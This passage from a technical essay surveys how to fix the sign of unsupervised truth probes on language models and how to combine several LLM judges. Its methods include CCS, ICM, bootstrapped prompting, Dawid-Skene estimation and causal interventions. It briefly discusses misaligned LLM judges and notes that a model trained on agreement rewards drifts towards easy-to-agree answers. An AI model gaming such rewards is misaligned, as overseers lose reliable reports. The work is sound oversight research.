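The test tolerates some errors by the probe. Suppose half of all statements are true and the probe, given the right sign, would classify 70% of them correctly, with independent errors. When it puts two statements in opposite groups, they differ in truth 58% of the time. In another 21% of cases both are false, so the claim that both are true is still false, as the test assumes. That assumption fails only in the remaining 21%, where both are true. If the probe is also 70% accurate on joined statements, each "both" claim points to the right sign about 62% of the time, and about 50 of them give 95% confidence. That many are easy to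 write. But if the probe is right about joined statements less than half the time, adding more of them increases confidence in the wrong sign.

### Whether probes work on joined statements

Few researchers have used the test. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) mentions the test in a footnote but, for simplicity, chooses the sign by accuracy on the test set.

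The test's main assumption is that the model works out whether a joined statement is true and represents the result in the same way as for a simple one. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence on this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They used correct answers to train probes on simple factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes then ranked true joined statements above false ones more often than not, for both "and" and "or". On three topics, the probes did noticeably better with "and".

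*CCS on compound sentences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar experiment with CCS itself. The experiment uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the accuracy of random probes and of CCS probes trained on single answers.

| Model and probe | Single answers | "Both" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, CCS | 75.9% | 74.8% | 63.8% |
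| Llama 2 70B, random | 60.2% | 58.4% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, CCS | 75.9% | 75.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, random | 65.4% | 57.3% | 55.1% |

The probes performed almost as well after moving from single answers to "both" claims. The post suggests that "either" did worse because people sometimes use it to mean "one but not both". The two meanings differ only when both parts are true. The conjunction test is meant for pairs in which one part is false, so "either" might do better there.

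However, random probes scored well above 50%, which suggests that the correct answers were used to choose the better sign for each probe. If that choice was made separately for each kind of statement, a probe that reversed true and false on joined statements would still score 75%. The conjunction test fails for such a probe, so the figures can't show that the test would work.

### How mean subtraction can erase the signal

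The standard CCS procedure causes a further problem. If the groups are accurate, all the "both" claims in the test are false, so in their contrast pairs every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true. Subtracting the average of the "Yes" texts removes whatever they have in common, including the fact that they are false.

Fry and colleagues show that a trained CCS probe predicts "Yes" exactly when

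$$\theta^\top(\phi^+ - \phi^-) > 0,$$

where $\phi^+$ and $\phi^-$ are the activations for the two texts in a pair, after mean subtraction. Across the whole set, these differences average zero for any choice of $\theta$. The test needed that average to show that the "both" claims are false, so applying mean subtraction to those claims alone removes the signal.

Canavan and colleagues tested a similar case by training probes only on incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They expected mean subtraction to remove information about truth, but CCS and PCA did at least as well as with a balanced training set. Both did much worse when trained only on correct solutions. Perhaps some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, which would leave enough variation to find the right direction. But the researchers used correct answers to choose the sign, and AUROC doesn't change if every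 score shifts by the same amount. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the sign can be recovered from incorrect solutions alone, even though the direction can.

A researcher could instead subtract averages computed on the original simple questions. This assumes that "Yes" after a joined statement looks much like "Yes" after a simple one, apart from truth. Another option is to join statements at random, regardless of group. If half the statements are true, a quarter of the "both" claims will be true and three quarters false. After mean subtraction, these form two groups, and the smaller one is the true group. The sign then comes from knowing how common true "both" claims are, which logic makes predictable.

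### Base rates

Natural imbalances can serve the same purpose. Suppose four fifths of a collection of claims are false and a probe sorts them into groups of 62% and 38%. The larger group is probably the false one. If $\pi$ is the share of claims that are true and $a$ is the probe's accuracy with the right sign, equal for true and false claims, the share it puts in the true group is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (2a - 1)\left(\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

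A weak probe or a nearly even split brings this close to one half. The table shows how many unlabelled questions a 70% accurate probe needs for the larger group to be the right one 95% of the time.

| Share of the commoner answer | Expected size of the larger group | Unlabelled questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | about 45 |
| 60% | 54% | about 420 |
| 55% | 52% | about 1,700 |
| 51% | 50.4% | about 42,000 |
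| 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

When the base rate is 50%, the groups have the same expected size under either sign. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, so base rates could not have fixed the sign in their experiments.

The researcher only needs to know which answer is more common, not the exact rate. But if that belief is wrong, the method picks the wrong sign, and more data makes this more likely. Even a correct belief can mislead if the probe makes one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose 40% of claims are true, and a probe correctly classifies 90% of the true claims but only 50% of the false ones. It is 66% accurate, and it puts 66% of the claims in its true group. A researcher who correctly believes that most claims are false will label this larger group false, which reduces accuracy to 34%.

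Mean subtraction also makes the imbalance harder to see, because it moves the probe's dividing line towards the larger group. Suppose 80% of claims are true, and the scores of true and false claims form two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. A line halfway between the centres would split the claims about 70% to 30%. After mean subtraction, the split would be about 54% to 46%.

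Base rates are most useful for fixing the sign when one answer is rare, but unsupervised probes may work badly in that case. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method achieved an AUROC above 0.75. Knowing that most sequences are safe would fix the sign, but the probe might still separate safe sequences from malicious ones poorly.

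### Training a probe on the label words

Another way to set the sign is to use the words for the two answers. In *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024) first train a probe on these words alone. For film reviews, they run "negative" and "positive" through the language model, record the activations, and train the probe to output 0 for the first and 1 for the second. They then train it on the reviews, without labels. The probe therefore starts this second stage closer to one of the two signs.

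Their probe is a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. It gives each text in a contrast pair a score and converts the two scores into probabilities that sum to one, so it doesn't need CCS's consistency term. The loss rewards confident predictions and includes an entropy term that keeps all the probabilities from collapsing to 0 and 1. The researchers train nine probes and keep the most confident.

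They ran the method twice, setting the sign once from the correct answers and once from the initial training. The table gives the F1 scores, out of 100, in that order. F1 combines the share of the items a classifier picks out that are correct with the share of all correct items that it picks out.

| Language model | Film and product reviews | Contract clauses | Legal issues in online posts |
|---|---|---|---|
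| Mistral-7B | 95.7 / 95.5 | 93.1 / 93.4 | 88.1 / 87.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.5 / 95.5 | 79.8 / 75.9 | 78.3 / 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 95.4 / 95.2 | 91.3 / 81.7 | 80.5 / 78.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.4 / 95.4 | 88.9 / 63.4 | 69.7 / 77.9 |
| DeBERTa | 95.3 / 95.2 | 72.0 / 60.4 | 49.9 / 46.3 |

On reviews, the words worked as well as the correct answers. These scores are averages over two datasets, and one reversed probe would have brought an average down to around 50, so the method must have found the right sign for all five models on both datasets. It was much less reliable on the legal tasks, even though the prompts there contained six labelled examples per task and the initial training used those examples too. A simple vote among five labels would pick the wrong sign for an 80% accurate probe only about 6% of the time, so this seems a poor way to use labelled examples.

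The initial training probably affects more than the sign. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77.9 on legal issues when this training set the sign, but only 69.7 when the correct answers set it. Using the correct answers should usually give the better sign, so the initial training may have produced a better probe, although the difference could also be chance.

Wording can also affect how well a probe separates the groups. Scoville and colleagues replaced bare answers such as "Yes" and "No" with descriptions such as "Cap on liability" and "No cap on liability". Without these descriptions, the score on contract clauses fell from 93.4 to 86.5 with Mistral-7B and from 80.1 to 75.7 with Llama-3-8B, even when the sign was chosen using the correct answers. The method suits tasks where one description fits every example, and works less well on multiple-choice questions, where "A" means something different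 in each question.

Too little initial training doesn't set the sign, and too much gradually lowers performance. The reported results use 32 rounds for the Mistral models, 64 for the Llama models and 1,024 for DeBERTa. Choosing these numbers by F1 score would require labelled answers.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues rely on the language model's understanding of words more directly. Their search for labels that predict one another, called internal coherence maximization (ICM), has the model label claims as "True" or "False" instead of training a probe. For a dataset $D$ of claims $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, the mutual-predictability score is

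$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

To calculate each term, the method hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. A second term, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, counts pairs of labels that break a logical rule. The overall score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

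where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms and usually starts at 50.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually. It starts by giving random labels to eight randomly chosen claims. It then repeatedly picks a claim and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels. If the new label contradicts an existing one, the method tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best. It accepts any change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape from poor sets of labels. It accepts fewer of these score-lowering changes as the search continues. A change that lowers the score by one point has a 90% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 46% chance after a thousand steps.

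One of the paper's examples shows how the meanings of words can determine the sign. Two of its four claims are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two are a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. A logical rule requires the claims in each pair to have opposite labels, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of these treat honesty and correct code alike, and they are mirror images of each other. The one that calls honesty more harmless scores higher because the model has learned what "harmless" and "True" mean. If the labels were "foo" and "bar", the mirror images should score about the same.

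The prompts always contain such words. Mathematical solutions end with "I think this Claim is", followed by "True" or "False". For chatbot replies, the claim is that one response is "more helpful and harmless" than another. When Wen and colleagues used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, they added "honest" to the description. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

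In another experiment, the researchers started the search on TruthfulQA with eight wrong labels. Accuracy fell only moderately, although mutual predictability alone might have led the method to a completely reversed set of labels. This suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words pulled the labels back towards the right sign.

The rule that two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be true could also help fix the sign. If a problem has three different answers and one is correct, the correct labelling obeys the rule, but reversing it breaks the rule by marking two different answers as true. For chatbot replies, the rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. Reversing a correct pair of labels still satisfies this rule, so the sign has to come from the wording.

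### Bootstrapped few-shot prompting

A simpler method turned out to give much of the same benefit. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested the parts of ICM separately. They measured how much of the gap each method closed between asking the model with no examples and showing it many examples with correct labels:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{no examples}}{\text{correct labels} - \text{no examples}}$$

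Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of this gap. On the chatbot replies, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within one percentage point of the accuracy with correct labels. Since random labels carry no information about which answers are right, the sign must have come from what the model had already learned about the words in the prompt.

Their best simple method adds bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as examples for the next. The model first labels some claims without examples. Eight of these, half labelled "True" and half "False", go into a prompt for labelling a new set of claims, and up to 128 of those newly labelled claims go into the final prompt. Between rounds, the method applies the logical rules by keeping the model's most confident answer to each question and marking conflicting answers false. The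 method recovered 83–100% of the gap. Training the model on labels produced in a similar way recovered 91–99% of the corresponding gap for training.

These results came from training on about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse but didn't produce the gain seen with correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, whereas unsupervised labels mostly draw out what it has already learned.

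They also had trouble reproducing ICM, even after its authors confirmed the settings. On the chatbot replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but finding the peak requires correct answers. ICM also took hours to label 256 examples, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

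### How far these methods are label-free

On TruthfulQA, both ICM and the bootstrapping experiments used the correct answers to define their logical rule, which required all true answers to a question to have one label and all false answers to have the other. Six possible answers can be labelled in 64 ways, and the rule leaves only two. It doesn't determine which of the two is right, so it preserves the sign ambiguity, but it removes most of the feature ambiguity. If the model confidently labels one false answer as false, the rule gives every other false answer the same label, including those the model would label with low confidence. The strong TruthfulQA results are therefore poor evidence of what the methods can do without labels.

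The mathematics and chatbot experiments don't have this problem, but people still have to choose the claims, write the task description and decide which answers contradict each other. The datasets were also roughly balanced, which suits prompts that show equal numbers of "True" and "False" labels. In their announcement of ICM, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs human input such as a task description. One of them later became more sceptical that mutual predictability was responsible for the results. A commenter replicating the work gave more credit to the logical rules and to "semantic anchors", the commenter's term for words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness".

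Describing a task takes far less work than labelling thousands of examples, and it can be done for questions that nobody can answer. But the model learned the word "true" from people, who also apply it to false statements they believe. The word will usually give the right sign, since people presumably call true statements "true" more often than they do false ones. It is weaker evidence about which feature the model has used. Canavan and colleagues found that many methods return a more prominent feature even when the prompt asks for truth. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their techniques to draw out superhuman knowledge, because the methods might settle on prominent, consistent human beliefs that are wrong.

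## Several prompts, models or judges as independent views

Logical rules, base rates and wording mostly help show which of two groups is the true one. Comparing several sources can also help show whether the groups correspond to true and false at all. If three witnesses who have never met give the same account, it is probably accurate, because their mistakes would rarely coincide. A researcher can treat several models, prompts or human judges as such witnesses. If they make mistakes independently, the researcher can even work out how accurate each one is from how often they agree, but language models tend to make the same mistakes.

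### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate how often observers make errors in a patient's record when nobody knows the right answers. Their method starts with a guess at those answers, such as the majority vote. It calculates how often each observer would be wrong if the guess were right, then revises the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. This is an example of expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with hidden quantities.

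A simple case shows why agreement contains this information. Suppose half of a set of statements are true. Let $y$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $v_i$ be the verdict of view $i$, coded the same way. View $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, on true and false statements alike. Define $b_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is also the average of $v_i y$. It is 1 for a view that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong.

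The key assumption is conditional independence. Among the true statements, and separately among the false ones, one view's mistakes must not help to predict another's. The average product of two verdicts is then

$$M_{ij} = E[v_i v_j] = E[v_i y]\,E[v_j y] = b_i b_j.$$

Calculating $M_{ij}$ doesn't require any correct answers. It is the share of statements on which the two views agree, minus the share on which they disagree. With three views, the unknown reliabilities of views 2 and 3 cancel:

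$$\frac{M_{12}M_{13}}{M_{23}} = \frac{(b_1 b_2)(b_1 b_3)}{b_2 b_3} = b_1^2$$

Suppose the three views are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, so that $b$ is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

| Pair of views | How often they agree | $M_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

The formula gives $b_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $b_1$ is 0.8 and view 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80% and 70% for the other two views. With 1,000 unlabelled statements, the estimate for view 1 has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Checking view 1 against about 140 trusted labels would be equally precise.

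Two views are not enough to determine how accurate each one is. If they agree on 74% of statements, they could be 90% and 80% accurate, or 100% and 74% accurate.

The result also holds when true statements are more or less common than false ones and each view has different error rates on the two kinds. The seven unknowns are the share of true statements and two error rates for each view. Three yes-or-no verdicts have eight possible patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. A theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s guarantees a single solution, which matching counts alone would not. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) use it in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* to show that three conditionally independent views identify a hidden class, up to swapping the names of the classes. For two classes, each view only has to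 respond differently to the two classes.

The result also extends to more than two hidden classes. With $r$ classes, $2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1$ yes-or-no views are enough for almost all values of the error rates. If the views respond to both truth and something else, such as a character's opinion, the two properties form four classes, and five views would usually be enough to separate them. A few trusted labels could then show which classes contain the true statements. But the researcher has to know the number of classes in advance, and the views must be independent within each one.

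### Choosing the sign

The square root of $b_1^2$ can be either 0.8 or −0.8. If the views were 10%, 20% and 30% accurate, every pair would agree as often as before. The products do determine the signs relative to one another, because if only view 2 were reversed, it would disagree with the other two more often than not. So only one bit is missing, the overall sign, however many views there are.

Either one source known to beat chance or a few trusted labels can supply this bit for all the sources. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) suggests assuming instead that most sources beat chance. This is plausible for ordinary questions, but less so for questions that invite common misconceptions.

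Their method handles many sources at once. They replace the average product of two verdicts with the covariance, which subtracts the part due to each source's overall tendency to answer "Yes". If $\pi_i$ is a source's average accuracy across the two classes, and $c$ is the share of true statements minus the share of false ones, the covariance of two independent sources is

$$q_{ij} = (2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)(1 - c^2).$$

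The last factor is the same for every pair, so the views can still be ranked without knowing how many statements are true. But the factor does affect the estimated accuracies. If 80% of statements are true, applying the three-view formula to these covariances would give view 1 an accuracy of 82% instead of 90%.

Parisi and colleagues then weight each source's vote by its estimated $2\pi_i - 1$. In the example, views 2 and 3 together outvote view 1, and the combined verdict is 90.2% accurate, hardly better than view 1 alone. More independent sources would raise accuracy further.

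### When views share mistakes

Now suppose view 1 is still 90% accurate, but views 2 and 3 are two copies of the same 70% accurate source. The copies always agree, so $M_{23} = 1$, while $M_{12}$ and $M_{13}$ are both $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. The formula gives

$$b_1^2 = \frac{0.32 \times 0.32}{1}, \qquad b_2^2 = b_3^2 = \frac{0.32 \times 1}{0.32} = 1.$$

It estimates view 1's accuracy at 66% and the copies' at 100%. The 66% is how often view 1 agrees with the copied source. A researcher who trusted these estimates would follow the copies and be right 70% of the time, but following view 1 would make them right 90% of the time.

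Partial dependence can also produce a wrong ranking. If view 3 copies view 2 on a random half of the statements and is otherwise independent, the formula estimates 71% for view 1 and 88% for the other two. The ranking becomes wrong once view 3 copies view 2 on more than about a fifth of the statements.

These errors occur because the formula finds whatever best explains the agreement, which may not be truth. Three sources could each report a popular belief, with independent mistakes. The formula would then correctly estimate how accurately each one reports the belief, but nothing in their answers would show that the belief was false. Independent views therefore resolve the feature ambiguity only if truth is the main thing they have in common.

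Three views can't usually expose the problem, because the simple formula has three unknowns and three measurements to fit. Four views provide a check. If they are independent, then

$$M_{12}M_{34} = M_{13}M_{24} = M_{14}M_{23}.$$

If views 1 and 2 are 90% and 80% accurate, and views 3 and 4 are copies of a 70% accurate source, the first product is 0.48 and the other two are about 0.08. Parisi and colleagues show more generally that when a group of sources, which they call a cartel, aims at a target other than truth, the covariances have two underlying patterns instead of one. Their method tolerates a small cartel, but only because the honest sources dominate. If there were two large groups, the covariances alone would not show which was honest.

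Some conclusions about judges hold even if their errors are correlated. If two judges disagree on 40% of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one judge must be wrong on at least 20% of the questions. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this kind of reasoning, using equations that include unknown terms for the correlations between judges. Such checks can prove that judges are making errors but not that they are right, since two judges who always agree could both always be wrong.

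### How correlated language models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement could come from wrong answers that would tempt any model, but errors were more alike between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for company and architecture, so the models one would most like to compare may be the least independent.

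These figures don't carry over directly to yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same. The relevant measure there is how often models are wrong together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on a panel of nine models that classified how pairs of texts relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. With independent errors, the expected number would have been less than one.

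A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent votes. For $N$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise that number above about 2.6.

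Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent models. But some of this correlation comes from the events themselves. Two sensible forecasters who give an event a 70% chance will be off by the same amount if it doesn't happen.

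*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose why students were struggling in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the consensus of two human raters. The paper attributes the difference to shared bias. However, the two humans scored only about 0.59 with each other before resolving their disagreements, so part of the gap may reflect how hard the dialogues were to classify.

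Asking the same model repeatedly gives even less new information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, with ten ratings per item. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

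They then fitted a Dawid-Skene-style model, which assumes that the ratings are independent. In all 42 settings, its 95% intervals for how often a judge accepted a wrong answer missed the value calculated from human labels, and it underestimated the judges' total error rate. As with the two copies, repeated mistakes made the judges look more accurate than they were.

### Methods that allow for dependence

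Zhang and Martinez let each item have its own probability of acceptance, so a judge can be consistently wrong about some items. This adds one unknown, the correlation between ratings of the same item, and raises the number of ratings needed from three to five. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the new 95% intervals contained the human-based value about 90% of the time. If the correlation is exactly one, every rating of an item is the same and no number of ratings is enough.

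The unlabelled model still has to fix the sign by assuming that a judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If a judge does the opposite, the model returns the reversed solution. Adding labelled items removes the need for this assumption. But for judges that can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, labels improved the estimated share of right answers, not the classification of individual items.

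Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the dependence between judges. They use the Ising model, a formula from physics, to give each pair of judges a number for how strongly their votes tend to go together. In the most flexible version, this number can differ between true and false items. They fitted it without labels to the votes of six models on three tasks.

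| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Model of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is correct | 60% | 61% | 68% |

They also prove that adding judges may not fix majority voting, even when every judge beats chance. Suppose judges agree strongly on true statements, but agree on the wrong answer for a fifth of them. On false statements, they lean only mildly towards the right answer. With unlimited judges, the majority would still be wrong about a fifth of the true statements. A method that treated strong agreement as a sign of truth, whichever answer the judges agreed on, would make almost no errors.

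This works because the judges agree more strongly on true statements than on false ones. If they agreed just as strongly on both, their votes would not show which unanimous answers were wrong. *AGORA* (2026), which weights model judges by their estimated reliability, tracked human ratings better than standard methods on 100 random panels. According to the paper, the method inherits any bias all the judges share.

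Another approach relaxes the requirement for three views. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto, 2026) uses several unlabelled collections that contain the same classes in different, unknown proportions. For truth elicitation, these might be one collection of mostly true statements and another of mostly false ones. The method subtracts some of one collection from the other until two measurements are independent in the remainder. Under certain conditions, the remainder must be a single class.

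Researchers can check this independence on held-out data instead of having to assume it. But true statements would have to look alike in both collections, and the method doesn't identify which class contains them. A property other than truth that varied between the collections could also pass the check.

### Several prompts to one model

Prompts are the easiest source of extra views, because one model can answer the same question phrased in many ways. Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 prompts per dataset to test CCS. They subtracted the average activations separately for each prompt, then trained one probe on all of them. Accuracy varied less across prompts with CCS than when asking the model directly, with average standard deviations of 3.2 and 6.1 percentage points, respectively.

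A steadier probe isn't necessarily more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues compared one prompt template with several and found no systematic gain from using several. Multiple templates helped slightly with questions about a passage on two of their three models, but a single template did slightly better on film reviews with Chinchilla and on topic classification with T5.

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed the wording of prompts for TruthfulQA. With a plain prompt, unsupervised probes on Chinchilla did poorly. Adding an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths made them more accurate. The differences were less systematic on the other two models. They argue that a probe for truth shouldn't depend on such an instruction. The instruction may have helped the model work out the right answer, rather than merely changing which feature the probe found.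 Either way, someone without correct answers would not know which prompt to choose.

A researcher could require the probe to give the same answer under every phrasing. If $\tilde p_k$ is its averaged prediction for a question under prompt $k$, one could add the penalty

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_{k<l} (\tilde p_k - \tilde p_l)^2.$$

This would rule out a probe that responds to an accident of wording, such as a word that appears in only some of the prompts, but not one that responds to a property of the question itself. Suppose a probe always predicts $h$, which is 1 for questions about pleasant events and 0 for the rest. Paraphrasing a question doesn't change whether the event is pleasant, so every $\tilde p_k$ equals $h$ and the penalty is zero. The same is true of a probe that tracks political leaning or popular belief. Reversing all the answers also leaves the penalty unchanged, so paraphrases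 don't determine the sign.

The penalty is more useful when researchers deliberately vary a suspected rival to truth across the prompts. In the experiments with Alice, the invented film expert, each review came with one randomly chosen opinion. If a researcher instead drew a new opinion at random for each of nine prompts about the same review, all nine opinions would match in only about one in 256 reviews. A probe that tracked Alice's opinion would then give inconsistent answers and incur a large penalty. But the researcher has to think of the rival first and vary it without changing the right answer.

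### Paying for agreement

Economists have studied a similar problem with people. In peer prediction, nobody can check every report, so an organiser pays people according to how well their reports match other people's. The aim is to make honest reporting worthwhile. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, use the example of students who grade one another's essays.

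Giving students a fixed reward for each matching grade would encourage them to call every essay good. Some schemes avoid this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each student gives each grade. Suppose half the essays are good and two students each judge 90% of them correctly, with independent errors. They agree 82% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, so their average reward is 0.32. If both call every essay good, they always agree, but the agreement expected by chance is also 100%, so their reward is zero.

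However, the students still earn 0.32 if both swap "good" and "bad", which is the sign ambiguity again. They could also skip the reading and call an essay good if it is longer than average. They would then agree every time, against an expected 50%, and earn 0.5, more than they earn by grading honestly. Length, which is easy to observe, would have replaced quality, just as a salient feature can replace truth in a probe.

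Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on the reports can rule this out in every setting, unless the organiser knows in advance how the relevant judgments are distributed. They then allow a teacher to check some of the essays. One option is to pay for accuracy on the checked essays and use peer prediction on the rest. A simpler option is to pay for accuracy on the checked essays and a constant amount for the others. If $p$ is the share of essays checked, the simple scheme makes honest work worthwhile once

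$$p \times (\text{extra reward for honest work when checked}) \ge \text{cost of the effort}.$$

If honest work earns a student 0.4 more on a checked essay and skipping the effort is worth 0.1, the teacher has to check a quarter of the essays.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, all the peer prediction schemes they examined need at least as many checks as the constant payment to make honesty the best outcome for the whole group. This holds even though peer prediction uses extra information, because it also rewards students for agreeing on length, and the checks have to overcome this additional incentive. With the constant payment, each student's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do.

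The theorem applies to people who choose their reports in response to payment, not to verdicts that already exist. For existing verdicts, agreement between independent sources can still reduce the number of labels needed. A language model trained with a reward for agreement is more like the students, because training can shift its answers towards whatever is easiest to agree on.

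## Changing activations to find the feature the model uses

Comparing prompts, models or judges can't rule out a property that all of them share. Similarly, within a single network, one feature might track whether a statement is true and another whether people often repeat it. The two would rise and fall together on ordinary facts, so observing the model on more of them wouldn't show which feature it uses to choose its answers.

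Changing activations can show which feature the model uses if the change affects only one of the candidate features. In practice, this is hard to do, and it is even harder to tell a feature for truth from a feature for the answer the model is about to give.

### What interventions can identify

Causal representation learning is the study of when data can reveal hidden variables and their effects on one another. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example with two hidden variables, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and two measurements, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In one account, $Z_2$ influences $Z_1$:

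$$Z_1 = -Z_2 + \varepsilon_1,\quad Z_2 = \varepsilon_2,\quad X_1 = -2Z_1 + 2Z_2,\quad X_2 = 2Z_1 - Z_2$$

In another, the hidden variables are unrelated:

$$Z_1 = \varepsilon_1,\quad Z_2 = \varepsilon_2,\quad X_1 = -2Z_1 + 4Z_2,\quad X_2 = 2Z_1 - 3Z_2$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent noise with a variance of 1. Substituting them in gives $X_1 = -2\varepsilon_1 + 4\varepsilon_2$ and $X_2 = 2\varepsilon_1 - 3\varepsilon_2$ in both accounts, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. Changing the variance of $Z_2$ also affects the measurements identically in both. But removing the influence of $Z_2$ on $Z_1$ reduces the variance of $X_1$ from 20 to 8 in the first account and leaves it at 20 in the second.

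Squires and colleagues prove a general version of this for $d$ hidden variables that influence one another linearly and combine linearly into the measurements. Ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to recover the whole system. A perfect intervention removes the influence of a variable's causes but lets the variable keep varying. In the worst case, all $d$ interventions are necessary. Weaker interventions only change how a variable's causes influence it. One of these per variable is enough to determine which variables are upstream of which, but not every direct link.

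Even the full result leaves the variables unnamed, and it recovers their order only as far as the causal links determine it. A convention fixes their sign and scale by setting the largest weight for each variable to 1. If one of the variables were truth, the theorem would not determine which end of it was "true".

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows a more complicated relationship, in which the measurements are a polynomial function of the hidden variables. The method jointly trains an encoder that estimates the hidden variables and a decoder that reconstructs the measurements from those estimates. Under the paper's assumptions, reconstruction alone narrows the estimates to $\hat z = Az + c$, so each estimate may still mix all the hidden variables.

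They then add data in which something has held one variable, $z_i$, at a fixed value, and require one of the encoder's outputs to be constant on those data. The other variables are still changing freely, so an output that stays constant can't depend on them. That leaves

$$\hat z_k = e z_i + b.$$

The researcher doesn't need to know which variable was fixed or at what value. But $e$ can be positive or negative, so the sign ambiguity remains.

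If the relationship isn't a polynomial, one fixed value per variable isn't enough. In experiments with images of two balls, the average correlation between the learned and true positions was 33% to 43% with one fixed value per variable and 81% to 88% with nine. Weaker interventions may only separate the variables into groups.

### Where language models may not fit the theory

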